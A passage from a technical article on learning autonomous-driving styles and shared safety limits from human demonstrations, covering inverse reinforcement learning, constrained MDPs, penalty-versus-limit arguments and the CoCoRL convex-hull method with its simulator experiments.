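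These experiments are limited because nobody could get hurt, the leader did not react to the participant, and two minutes of following a car is little evidence of how someone turns across traffic. Majumdar and colleagues also note that their original algorithm would class a driver as cautious if they started out cautious and became risk-neutral halfway through. A driver who realises on the way that they are late could easily change like this.

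A more basic difficulty is that the envelope combines a driver's attitude to risk with the driver's beliefs about the odds. The participant who overweighted the chance of braking may have disliked risk or misjudged the odds. Mistaken beliefs may also make people less careful. Zhang and Steinbach found that drivers who rated themselves as more skilful than others were more likely to speed on freeways, run red lights and follow too closely or change lanes rapidly. Some of them may be no more willing to risk a crash than other drivers, but believe they are less likely to have one.

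### Inferring a style or setting one

*Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) describes a driver's style without modelling risk separately. It proposes that people teach their car how to drive by driving it themselves. The method represents a style as weights on measured quantities such as acceleration and distance to other cars, and uses IRL to find the weights that best match one person's driving. It reproduced different styles using data from real drivers. Learning from one person at a time avoids mixing different drivers' styles, but the car also learns to take the same risks as that person.

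*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) infers a style for every driver in a large dataset, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It scores each driver on safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. The safety score, for example, counts collisions, closeness to other objects and the time left before a possible collision. The method then subtracts the average for similar scenes, because almost anyone would score as safe on an empty motorway, puts the results on a common scale and adds some random noise. The resulting four numbers are the driver's *behaviour latent*. A network learns to generate driving that fits a given latent, and an engineer can change the numbers to get a different style.

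When the researchers turned up the safety number, the simulated drivers kept 97.9% of the recorded speed and the share standing still rose by only 0.9 percentage points, so the higher safety scores did not come merely from slowing everyone down. An early version had failed in that way on the speed setting, which rewards gentler speeds, with 76% of the simulated drivers stopping. Even in the final model, simulated drivers left the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as in the recordings by the end of eight seconds.

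This model is meant to create varied traffic for testing self-driving cars, not to drive one. Lu and colleagues state that the numbers don't recover what a driver was trying to achieve.

Researchers can also set a driving style without inferring it from anyone. In *Crisp-Drive*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy with conservative, moderate and aggressive modes. The policy learns by trial and error, first inside a network that predicts what will happen next and then in CARLA. Each mode has different penalties for collisions and leaving the lane, and different rewards for making progress and reaching the destination. During the later training, the researchers compare each attempt only with others in the same mode and situation, so that a mode with larger rewards doesn't dominate.

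They tested all three modes on the same Bench2Drive routes, and then ran 60 trials of each on a small, slow automated vehicle:

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging (simulator score) | 38 | 45 | 51 |
| Overtaking | 45 | 65 | 75 |
| Emergency braking | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Giving way | 65 | 65 | 45 |
| Obeying traffic signs | 72 | 70 | 65 |
| Successful vehicle trials, out of 60 | 56 | 57 | 53 |
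| Collisions in those trials | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The aggressive mode was better at merging and overtaking but worse at braking, giving way and obeying signs. There were too few collisions to give a reliable rate, but their number fits the simulator results. The conservative mode was no safer than the moderate one on most of these measures, though it left more room around obstacles in the vehicle trials. On the simulated routes, it mainly made the car worse at getting past other traffic.

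Han and colleagues don't have to work out why a recorded driver took a risk, but the car loses the chance to learn from the recordings how cautious people handle traffic.

### Which attitude should the car have?

In the driving-simulator study *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), participants tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They mistakenly believed that the style they favoured was their own. Their preferences also varied with the traffic situation, so one setting for the whole trip might not suit them.

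If this holds on real roads, a car that perfectly inferred its owner's attitude to risk could still drive in a way the owner disliked. The US survey makes the finding plausible. About 78% of the drivers questioned by Zhang and Steinbach said they drove more safely than others, and only 1% said less safely. Two-thirds thought other people drove more aggressively than they did.

Many people also take risks they don't approve of. In the same survey, 90% rated tailgating and quick lane changes as very or extremely dangerous, though 22% had recently done one or both. Nearly half had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, though 83% thought the people who mattered to them would disapprove of it. IRL infers priorities from behaviour, so it would treat all of this driving as evidence of what the drivers wanted.

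Speeding is a less clear case, because many drivers defend it. AAA Western and Central New York's *New Research Finds Most Drivers Think Speeding is Normal* reports that nearly half of US drivers believe keeping up with traffic is safer than obeying the speed limit. It also cites the national road safety agency's finding that speeding was a factor in nearly 30% of traffic deaths in 2024. A car that obeys the limit on a fast road may annoy its passenger and the drivers behind it, but one that keeps up with traffic takes on whatever risk most other drivers are taking.

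The passenger's preference isn't enough to settle the question, since pedestrians and people in other cars share the danger without choosing it. Tesla's speed profiles let the person in the car make part of the decision, but the developer still decides what the fastest setting permits.

In a master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) proposes making this decision explicit. The method learns the general mechanics of driving from a mix of calm and aggressive drivers. It splits the reward into the car's own progress and the effect of its actions on nearby vehicles, and the designer sets a target for how the car should treat them. In tests that included a simulated intersection, this moved the policy towards the target. Koev argues that regulators could then inspect the target and check whether the car's behaviour matches it.

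## Why a single reward inferred from many drivers can be unsafe

A developer can run IRL on recordings of thousands of drivers to infer a single reward function, or a single penalty for dangerous driving, that fits everybody. The aim is to cancel out differences in destination and mood, leaving what the drivers have in common, such as how often they let themselves speed. Lindner and colleagues proved that this can fail even when every recorded driver was safe. Safety rules often work as limits, and a reward function can't always enforce a limit.

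### Limits and penalties

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions in which a policy collects as much reward as it can without exceeding certain limits. The problem is to choose a policy π that will:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξⱼ for every limit j

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action and r is the reward function. Each cost function cⱼ counts something undesirable, for example by giving 1 for every step spent too close to another car and 0 otherwise. The threshold ξⱼ is the highest total allowed. The discount factor γ makes later steps count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen. In this model, a policy is safe if it stays within all the thresholds.

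These limits apply to averages, so a safe policy can still exceed one on a particular trip. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a limit on each trip can be more restrictive. A threshold of zero rules out the cost. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives avoiding collisions with pedestrians as an example of a requirement better expressed as a hard limit than as a penalty.

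With a penalty, the policy maximises r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is the penalty for one unit of cost. If speeding incurs one unit of cost, a driver who gains more than λ from it will speed every time. If the cost is limited instead, the driver can't speed more than the limit allows, however much they gain from it.

### A reward with unsafe optimal policies

Suppose a car can drive home along either of two residential streets but may use each one for at most half of its trips. A policy that considers only the current situation can comply only by choosing each street with probability one half. An IRL algorithm that observes a driver doing this has to give both streets the same reward, because otherwise the driver would do better by always taking the street with the higher reward. But if the rewards are equal, taking the first street every time is also optimal, and that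 breaks the limit on that street.

Lindner and colleagues use this example, with abstract actions instead of streets, to prove that in some CMDPs every reward function that IRL could infer has unsafe optimal policies (their Proposition 1). This is because in some problems with limits every safe policy is random, but a problem without limits always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness.

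The proposition covers only some of the optimal policies. Choosing a street at random is safe and also optimal under the inferred reward, but the reward doesn't favor it over the other optimal policies.

### Two drivers who need different penalties

Proposition 2 concerns drivers with different purposes. Even if two drivers respect the same limits and the developer knows each driver's reward function, there may be no single penalty that makes both drivers' behaviour optimal when added to each reward function.

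The proof uses the two streets again. The first driver likes them equally and the second driver gains 1 more from the second street, but the limits force both drivers to split their trips evenly. The penalties on the two streets must be equal to explain the first driver's choices, but the penalty on the second street must be higher by 1 to explain the second driver's.

The same conflict arises with speeding. Suppose drivers may speed on at most 20% of trips. Speeding on a trip is worth 1 to driver A and 3 to driver B, and both speed on exactly 20% of trips. With a penalty of λ, driver A's net gain from speeding is 1 − λ. If that is positive, A should always speed, and if it is negative, A should never speed. Speeding on 20% of trips is optimal only if λ is exactly 1. For B, it has to be exactly 3. Now a new driver comes along who values speeding at 2:

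| Rule | Driver A (speeding worth 1) | New driver (worth 2) | Driver B (worth 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 20% | 20% of trips | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty of 1 | any share | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty of 2 | 0% | any share | 100% |
| Penalty of 3 | 0% | 0% | any share |

If the new driver is a self-driving car, the penalty inferred from A makes it speed on every trip. The penalty inferred from B stops it from speeding at all, which is safe, but then the car doesn't use an allowance that the human drivers used. The average of the two penalties is 2, and with that penalty the car gets the same reward whether it speeds on every trip or on none.

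Letting the gain from speeding vary between trips is more realistic, because people are more likely to speed when they are late. In this example, it removes the problem in Proposition 1, but the two drivers still need different penalties. Suppose A's gain varies evenly between 0 and 1.25. A's best use of the allowance is to speed on the fifth of trips where the gain is above 1, and a penalty of 1 reproduces this exactly, without random choices. If B's gain varies evenly between 0 and 3.75, the right penalty is 3. A car whose gain varies evenly between 0 and 2.5 needs a penalty of 2. With A's penalty it speeds on 60% of trips, and with B's it never speeds.

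### Do random policies avoid the problem?

Maximum entropy IRL and related methods give every action some probability because they reward a policy for varying its actions. When the two streets have equal rewards, the policy chooses each one half the time, which is safe.

This holds more generally for a single driver. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates an earlier theorem that any policy giving every action some probability is the optimal varied policy for some reward function. A car that uses this reward function, with the same task and the same weight on variety, will therefore behave as the driver did, and will keep to the limits on average if the driver did. In this sense, random policies are an exception to Proposition 1.

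This solution works only if the car is trained with the same weight that was used to infer the penalty. With a weight of 1, a driver who gains v from speeding and faces a penalty of λ speeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(λ−v)). If driver A gains 1 from speeding and speeds on 20% of trips, λ must be about 2.39. If the developer then trains the car with a weight of 2, a car with A's priorities will speed on a third of trips. These policies also can't exactly reproduce a driver who never takes a certain action, which matters for hard limits such as never hitting a pedestrian.

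Random policies don't solve the problem of different drivers. The penalty that explains B is now about 4.39. A car that values speeding at 2 would speed on 40% of trips with A's penalty and 8% with B's. Fitting one penalty to both drivers gives about 3.68. This matches their combined speeding but predicts that A speeds on 6% of trips and B on 34%, which is well over the limit B actually respected.

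Lindner and colleagues used maximum entropy IRL for their main comparisons. At a simulated junction, policies learned with this method often broke the speed and distance limits, especially after the task changed.

### When a penalty is enough

A penalty can work well for a car that will do the same task as the driver. Methods that infer limits usually learn a cost function and then adjust its weight, λ, until the policy keeps within the limit. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that, for a single task, the separate adjustment is unnecessary if the algorithm is allowed to learn a cost function of any size, because it can build the right weight into the cost. The paper's simpler method did as well as earlier ones, or better, on a set of simulated control tasks.

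Under fairly mild conditions, the best score under a limit equals the best score under the right penalty, once the policy gets credit for its allowance. For driver A, speeding on 20% of trips at a gain of 1 gives an average of 0.2. With a penalty of 1, the net gain from speeding is zero and the credit for the allowance is 1 × 0.2, so the total is again 0.2. But the total is 0.2 however often A speeds, so the penalty doesn't determine a safe policy even though the scores match. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) likewise gives a simple example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the policy that is best under the limits.

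A car can avoid this problem by keeping a running total of how much of its limit it has used. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this total to the description of the current situation and penalises only runs that exceed the limit. If the penalty is large enough, every optimal policy is safe. In the speeding example, the car could speed on one trip in five and detect when it had used up its allowance. But the developer needs to know the limit first, so this method can enforce a limit but can't learn one from recordings.

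In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare learning a penalty with learning a separate cost function from a single expert. The penalty needs less data, as their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for the cost function by a factor of about 1/(1−γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. But a penalty may stop working when the reward or the environment changes, because a larger reward can cancel it out. For example, a transferred penalty of 1 does not outweigh a reward of 2 for speeding. Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that a transferred cost function keeps the policy safe in the critical situations that the old and new environments share.

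### A separate weight for each driver

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) reply in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that Proposition 2 doesn't apply to their method, because the method scales the penalty separately for each task. Driver i maximises rᵢ − λᵢc, where all drivers share the cost function c but each has their own weight λᵢ.

This resolves the speeding example. Kim and colleagues set the limit on average cost to zero when learning from several tasks, so the 20% allowance must be built into the cost function. Suppose the cost is 0.8 for a trip with speeding and −0.2 for any other trip. The average cost is then zero or less exactly when the driver speeds on at most 20% of trips. With a weight of 1 on the cost, driver A scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 by speeding and 0.2 by not speeding, so 20% is an optimal share. It is also optimal for driver B, who scores 0.6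 either way with a weight of 3.

The new car uses the learned cost function but neither of the weights. Its own weight, λ, is set during training. λ rises when the car speeds more than the allowed amount and falls when it speeds less, until it settles around 2. At exactly 2, speeding and not speeding score equally well, so the difficulty in Proposition 1 returns. The training algorithm handles this by returning a random mix of the policies produced during training. If a fifth of those policies always speed and the rest never do, the mix keeps speeding within the allowed amount.

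Proposition 2 rules out one fixed penalty for all drivers, but learning a shared limit may still be possible. Lindner and colleagues and Kim and colleagues agree on this. Kim and colleagues also cite the proposition as a reason why running ordinary IRL on the combined data isn't enough.

The reply depends on knowing each driver's reward. If the developer doesn't know what speeding is worth to B, a gain of 3 with a weight of 3 and a gain of 1 with a weight of 1 fit the recordings equally well. A single cost function may also not be enough. At the two streets, the limits have to keep a driver who prefers the first street from overusing it, and a driver who prefers the second from overusing that one. No single cost function can do both, whatever positive weights the drivers get.

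### Recovering rewards from several drivers

If developers could work out each driver's true reward, they could separate the destination from the caution, but even one driver's reward is hard to recover. In the setting Rolland and colleagues study, a single driver's behaviour leaves as many free numbers in the reward function as there are possible situations.

A second driver can remove nearly all of this ambiguity in the reward if both drivers have the *same* reward function but face different conditions or discount the future differently. Rolland and colleagues build a matrix from the two discount factors and the probabilities of each action's outcomes in each driver's environment. The developer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if this matrix has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of situations (so rank 159 for 80 situations).

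No number of drivers is enough to recover the reward if some part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of everything else. A reward function could include a bonus for sunshine, and no driver's behaviour would reveal it. This ambiguity does little harm, since the car can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which an imperfectly identified reward is still good enough to train a policy for a new environment.

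Drivers with different destinations violate the main assumption of a single reward, because each one adds a new unknown reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes methods that infer several reward functions at once. These methods must also work out which recordings belong to which reward, which is harder when the number of rewards is unknown. One driver may need several rewards, since people drive differently before, during and after a merge. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead models each driver's behaviour individually.

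Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, tested whether particular reward functions could explain how ten people drove on a three-lane motorway in a simulator. Their algorithm sorts candidate rewards, rather than picking one, into those that almost certainly fit a driver, those that almost certainly don't, and those it can't classify from the data. They designed a plausible reward by hand that penalised changing lane, having a car in front and having the right-hand lane occupied. The algorithm ruled it out for four of the drivers and couldn't classify it for the other six. It ruled out the opposite reward, which favoured all of these things, for all ten.

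The only candidate reward that fitted all ten drivers gave each driver points for doing whatever that driver had done, which amounts to behaviour cloning. Lazzati and colleagues prove that something like this is hard to avoid when the data contain only the actions of a driver who always does the same thing in the same situation. With no evidence of where other actions lead, any reward that is certain to fit must give the driver's own action at least as many immediate points as any alternative, so it can't represent braking as unpleasant now but worthwhile later.

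The test was a small illustration. It reduced 25 traffic measurements to 80 possible situations, which made the drivers look more erratic than they were. It also didn't check for limits, so a driver who stayed in lane because of a limit on lane changes would have looked much like one who disliked changing lanes.

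## Learning shared limits from drivers with unknown purposes: the CoCoRL intersection experiment

A developer who can't recover the drivers' rewards may still be able to learn the limits they share. When drivers want different things but respect the same limits, their driving taken together roughly shows what is allowed. Lindner and colleagues built a method on this idea, called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL).

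The alternative is to infer each driver's reward and the shared limits together. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which reviews methods for learning limits from demonstrations, notes that infinitely many combinations of reward and limit fit the same recordings. One method it describes gets a single answer by assuming that the reward and the limit are both linear. Another infers a reward and splits it into two parts. The first part represents the task and is built from quantities that engineers usually pick by hand. The remainder serves as the limit on new tasks.

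Many other methods need the reward as an input. For example, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) assumes that the developer can observe the rewards but doesn't know the limits. CoCoRL needs neither the rewards nor the limits, but it does need a list of quantities to measure.

### Building the safe set

These measured quantities are called *features*. A developer might choose speeding and being too close to another car. CoCoRL then has four steps:

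1. Estimate each driver's *feature expectations*, f(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)], by averaging over that driver's recordings. This gives one discounted total per feature. Multiplying a total by 1 − γ turns it into a rate, and the examples below use rates because they are easier to read.
2. Treat each driver as a point with one coordinate per feature, and take the *convex hull* of the points. With two features, this is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them. It contains every weighted average λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ) whose weights are at least zero and add up to 1.
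3. Turn each flat face of the hull into a constraint.
4. Give the car its own reward function and find the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying all of these constraints. Any algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes will do.

The earlier speeding example has only one feature. If one driver never speeds and another speeds on 20% of trips, the hull is the range from 0% to 20%. Neither human's penalty was right for the new driver, but under this rule the new driver speeds on 20% of trips, which is what the real limit allows.

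With two features the hull is a flat shape. Take three invented drivers:

| Driver | Trips with speeding | Time too close to another car |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0% | 0% |
| Fast | 20% | 2% |
| Tailgating | 0% | 10% |

Their hull is a triangle, and its sides give three constraints, in percentages:

- speeding ≥ 0
- closeness + 0.4 × speeding ≤ 10
- closeness ≥ 0.1 × speeding

A car that speeds on 10% of trips and is too close 4% of the time satisfies all three. A car that speeds on 20% of trips and is too close 10% of the time doesn't, although it would be safe if those percentages were the real limits. Recording a fourth driver who reaches both limits would bring that car inside the hull.

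The last constraint is strange because it requires a car that speeds to sometimes get too close to others. It appears because every recorded driver who sped also did this, and CoCoRL has no information about whether getting closer or staying farther away is dangerous. A developer who is sure that keeping more distance is never less safe could delete the constraint, but that would be the developer's own assumption.

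### Why the hull is safe and why it can't be larger

CoCoRL assumes that every real limit applies to a weighted sum of the features, so that the cost of a policy is Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ · f(π), where φⱼ is a list of weights. Suppose the limit on some cost is 0.20, and two drivers have average costs of 0.05 and 0.15. A car that tosses a coin before each trip to decide which driver to copy has an average cost of 0.10. This is within the limit because an average of numbers within a limit is also within it. The same holds for any weights, any number of drivers and every limit at once, so any mixture of safe drivers' policies is also safe.

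The car doesn't have to toss a coin, because its costs depend only on its feature expectations. Any policy with the same feature expectations as a mixture has the same costs, even if its driving looks nothing like that of the people in the mixture. CoCoRL can therefore classify driving that nobody demonstrated as safe.

A clumsy driver who stays within the limits still contributes a safe point, but a single unsafe driver can extend the hull past a real limit.

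Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull is the largest set a developer can guarantee is safe using only the demonstrations. For any point outside the hull, a straight line (or a flat surface, with more features) separates that point from all the drivers. That line could be the real limit, in which case every driver would be safe and the outside point would not. The drivers' behaviour would be consistent with this limit, because people who were indifferent between all the safe ways of driving could have chosen exactly what they did. For example, if drivers speed on 0% and 20% of trips, the limit could be exactly 20%, so a developer can't guarantee that 21% is safe, even if the real limit is 30%.

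*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calls this a worst-case or pessimistic constraint. Its opposite is a minimal constraint, which forbids only what is needed to explain the drivers' behaviour. A pessimistic constraint makes sense for a car if the developer would rather the car lose time than break a limit, but it can rule out a lot of good driving when the drivers are few or similar.

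These arguments require exact feature expectations, but a developer has to estimate them from recordings. A driver who speeds on 20% of trips could easily speed on 24 of 100 recorded trips, and the hull would then extend to 24%. Lindner and colleagues show that with enough recordings of each driver, the policy exceeds the limits by no more than a small chosen margin, with high probability. As with most averages, halving the margin takes about four times as many recordings.

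### How many drivers the method needs

A hull built from a few drivers may be too small to be useful. Lindner and colleagues measure the loss as *regret*, meaning the reward of the best policy that is really safe minus the reward of the best policy inside the hull. They prove that regret goes to zero as more drivers are added, under these assumptions:

- The drivers' reward functions are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the car's reward function comes from the same distribution.
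- Rewards and costs are both weighted sums of the same features.
- Each driver does as well as possible by his or her own reward function within the limits. A second version of the theorem allows for drivers who only tend towards better choices.

In a model with finitely many situations and actions, the real safe set then has flat faces and finitely many corners, and one of the corners is always a best choice. Each driver reveals the corner that suits their priorities. The car's regret is zero if an earlier driver revealed the corner that is best for the car's task.

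Let N be the number of corners and δ the acceptable chance that the car has any regret. The theorem asks for this many drivers, k:

k > log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

With 100 corners and a 5% chance of failure, that is log(0.0005) / log(0.9995), or about 15,200.

The proof adds up how much each corner contributes to the chance of failure. If a share p of drivers need a certain corner, the chance that none of k drivers has revealed it is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that the car needs it is p. The corner therefore adds p(1 − p)ᵏ to the chance of failure. When p is below δ/N, this is less than δ/N because the car rarely needs the corner. When p is δ/N or more, the k given by the formula is large enough that (1 − p)ᵏ is at most δ/N. The N corners together therefore add at most δ.

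This count is generous. For any p, p(1 − p)ᵏ never gets much above 1/(2.72k), so the total over 100 corners is at most about 37/k, which falls to 5% at about 740 drivers. If all the corners were equally common, 299 drivers would be enough.

In the driving simulation described below, CoCoRL found policies with high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. That number isn't quite comparable with the 15,200, because high reward is a weaker standard than zero regret and the number of corners in the simulation is unknown. Still, the 15,200 looks like a poor guide to how much data the method needs in practice. A demonstration here means one driver with one set of priorities, and estimating that driver's feature expectations may take many recorded trips.

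The number of drivers required grows quickly with the number of features. If each feature can range independently from zero up to its own limit, the safe set is a box with 2ᵈ corners for d features. With four features, the box has 16 corners and the theorem requires about 1,840 drivers. With ten, it has 1,024 corners and the theorem requires about 203,000 drivers.

### The gridworld tests

Lindner and colleagues first tried CoCoRL in gridworlds, small grids of squares that a simulated agent moves around. The agent collects reward at certain goal squares, and the limits cap how often it may visit certain other squares. They ran the experiment 100 times with different random seeds.

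They compared CoCoRL with three ways of getting a shared penalty from maximum entropy IRL:

- Infer a reward function for each demonstrator separately and average them.
- Infer an individual part for each demonstrator and a shared part for all of them together.
- Use each demonstrator's true reward function and infer only the shared penalty.

The last of these had information that CoCoRL lacked. The tests used the goals each method had learned from, then new goals in the same grid, and then a grid where the agent's moves had different effects. CoCoRL's agents stayed safe in every test and did better than the agents trained with IRL, which often broke the limits.

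### The intersection tests

For driving, the researchers used highway-env, an open-source simulator that shows traffic from above in two dimensions. The non-profit Farama Foundation maintains the simulator, and its *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* describes a four-armed junction where one of the two roads has priority. In the current default version, a trip begins with up to ten other cars, and more arrive during it. The controlled car can aim for 0, 4.5 or 9 metres per second. It gets 1 point for arriving, up to 1 for driving fast and −5 for a collision.

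That default score combines progress and danger in one number, much like the penalties in the previous section. Lindner and colleagues instead used reward functions for the destination and the driver's preferences, such as a liking for speed, and separate limits on speeding, being too close to another car, colliding and leaving the road.

An optimisation program, rather than human drivers, produced the demonstrations by searching for the best driving for each reward function within the limits. It used a constrained cross-entropy method, which tries many settings of a driving controller, keeps the ones that do best while respecting the limits, and tries new settings close to those. The same kind of search then found the car's own policy inside the learned hull.

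There were three tests:

| Test | What the demonstrators did | What the car had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | Drove to various destinations with various preferences | The same kinds of journey |
| New task | Turned left or right | Go straight on |
| New traffic | Drove among defensive drivers | Drive among aggressive drivers |

CoCoRL's policies stayed within the limits in all three tests, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. The results come from only five random seeds, too few to establish how often the method would fail.

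The IRL policies earned reasonable rewards and usually avoided crashing, which would have lost them reward anyway. They broke the speed and distance limits because doing so increased their reward. Lindner and colleagues think the violations became much more frequent in the new task because the penalty was no longer the right size for the new reward, the weakness their Proposition 2 describes.

When CoCoRL can't find a policy inside the hull, the car defaults to standing still. This happens mainly when there are few demonstrations, so some of the method's safety in those cases comes from the car not moving. The results at 200 demonstrations are more convincing because the car was both safe and earning reward. On a real road, a car that stops permanently at the entrance to a junction is itself a hazard, and other drivers may take risks to get round it.

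The constraints still apply in the test with aggressive traffic because they refer only to the car's own rates of speeding, closeness to other cars and so on. A policy that meets them is within the limits whoever else is on the road. However, the developer has to measure those rates again in the new traffic, which means practising in a simulator or on a track. Aggressive drivers may also cut in so often that no useful policy can keep its distance as well as the demonstrators did.

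The comparison also included an idealised form of imitation learning, which leaves out the compounding errors that a trained network would make. The experiment therefore doesn't show how CoCoRL compares with the imitation-based systems that companies build.

The simulated traffic was also faulty. The other cars sometimes crash into each other and block the junction, which the Farama Foundation's *Intersection* page now attributes to an oversight in how they detect nearby cars. A newer version detects them better, but according to the Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* page, older versions keep the original behaviour so that researchers can reproduce earlier results. The CoCoRL experiment almost certainly used the faulty traffic. Every method was tested with the same cars, so the comparison between methods is probably still valid, but the absolute rates of reward and collision mean little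 outside the simulator.

A few other groups have tried to learn driving limits from demonstrations. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene* (2024) mentions CoCoRL among these efforts and notes that its driving test was in a 2D simulator. CoCoRL's experiment is a reasonable check that the mathematics works in simulated traffic, but it doesn't show whether real drivers, recorded by real sensors, would give a usable hull.

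### Choosing what to measure

The car could go straight on because the researchers had decided, before the learning began, to build the hull from only four features: speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road.

If the features had also included one for each destination, in the order left, straight and right, a driver who turned left would have the values (1, 0, 0) and one who turned right would have (0, 0, 1). Any mixture of these drivers would have a 0 for straight, but a car that went straight would have a 1, so it would be outside the hull however carefully it drove. Without the destination features, the car only has to keep its rates of speeding, crowding other cars, crashing and leaving the road within the range of the demonstrators.

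So the developer decides that turning left is a purpose and that speeding is a possible danger, and the recordings then determine how much speeding is acceptable. The recordings alone can't show which behaviours are purposes and which are dangers. If every driver turned at a junction, the recordings would be just as consistent with a ban on going straight on as with a limit on speeding.

Leaving out a feature can also hide a real limit. If all the drivers stopped at red lights but the developer didn't measure this, the constraints wouldn't cover red lights, and a car could run them to save time while staying inside the hull. The safety theorem would still be correct, but its assumption that all the limits depend on the chosen features would be false. Including every possible feature would create other problems, because each new one shrinks the range of approved driving and increases the number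 of drivers needed.

A subtler problem is that separate features for each behavior don't show which behaviors happen together. Suppose one driver speeds on 20% of trips and never tailgates, while another tailgates on 20% of trips and never speeds. The point halfway between them is a rate of 10% for each. A car that speeds and tailgates at the same time on 10% of trips has those rates, so it is inside the hull, though neither driver ever did anything so dangerous. To rule this out, a developer needs a separate feature for speeding while close to another car.

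The choice of features also affects which theorems apply. The safety guarantee covers the car that goes straight on, provided the real limits depend only on the four features. The regret theorem does not cover this car, because the destination is part of every driver's reward but isn't among the four features, and because none of the drivers had the car's purpose. The evidence that the car also drove well is therefore only experimental.

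### Limits on averages

The example limits in the appendix of Lindner and colleagues' paper are average rates: collisions in under 5% of steps and speeding in under 20%.

A 5% limit on collisions is far looser than it sounds. By default, a trip in the simulator lasts at most 13 seconds, according to the Farama Foundation, and a collision ends it. If the car makes one decision a second and completes 13 steps, 5% of steps is 0.65 collisions per trip, so almost two trips in three could end in a crash without breaking the limit. Loose limits are good enough for testing whether CoCoRL stays within the limits it is supposed to learn, which was the researchers' aim. But a car that counts as "safe" in their results could still crash far more often than a passenger would accept.

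Much tighter limits would be difficult to learn from recordings. If a driver makes 1,000 trips without a crash, the developer can be 95% confident only that the driver's crash rate is below about 0.3% per trip, and a rate of 0.3% would be terrible for a real car. If the developer used the recorded crash rate as the limit, the limit would be zero, which no car in real traffic can be sure of meeting. One crash by one unlucky driver would raise it to 0.1%. The rates of common events, such as following too closely, are much easier to estimate, so the method is better suited to setting a following distance than an acceptable crash rate.

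A limit on an average also lets the car choose when to use its allowance. People may do most of their speeding on wide, empty roads. A car with the same 20% allowance will speed wherever it gains most, which could be outside a school. If a limit on closeness or collisions doesn't prevent this, the developer has to measure speeding near schools as a separate feature.

### Does the car only repeat what people did?

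Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but argue that it forces the car to "simply replay previous expert behavior". In their view, it can't generalise meaningfully and may perform very badly on a new task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* repeats the objection and adds that the method automatically rejects a policy that explores situations and actions absent from the demonstrations.

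This is true of the gridworlds, where the features counted how often the agent took each action in each square. Together, those counts determine how the agent behaves everywhere it goes, so the hull contains only mixtures of the demonstrated policies, as long as the grid works the same way. An agent can't enter a square that every demonstrator avoided, even if the square is harmless and holds the new goal. The agents did well with new goals only because the demonstrators, between them, had visited enough of the grid.

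At the intersection, CoCoRL did more than replay old behaviour. Many ways of driving share the same four recorded rates, and the car went straight on when every demonstrator had turned. Whether CoCoRL merely replays demonstrations depends on how much detail the features record. With coarse features, the greater worry is that it allows too much, such as speeding and tailgating at once.

Part of the objection still holds, because even with coarse features, the car can't go beyond the rates in the recordings. Suppose that crossing a busy road means being too close to other cars 12% of the time, but the recorded drivers all turned and were too close at most 10% of the time. If the real limit is 15%, crossing would be safe, but CoCoRL would leave the car standing at the junction. More recordings of the same kinds of turn would not help if those drivers had no reason to be too close more often.

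To fix this, Kim and colleagues propose using what each driver stood to gain. A driver who could have saved a minute by edging closer, but didn't, gives some evidence of a limit, while a driver who had nothing to gain from edging closer gives none. CoCoRL treats both drivers the same way because it has no information about their rewards.

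## Learning shared limits when each driver's purpose is known

*Inverse constraint learning* infers drivers' limits from the rewards they passed up. The developer supplies each driver's reward function along with the recordings, and the algorithm looks for limits that explain why the driver didn't collect more reward. For example, if a driver known to be in a hurry lets a gap in the traffic pass, the gap was probably too small to be safe.

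### A game between two players

Kim and colleagues set the problem up as a game between two parts of a computer program. One part trains policies, and the other chooses a cost function that is meant to represent the hidden limit. For a single driver, the game is:

max over c and λ, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

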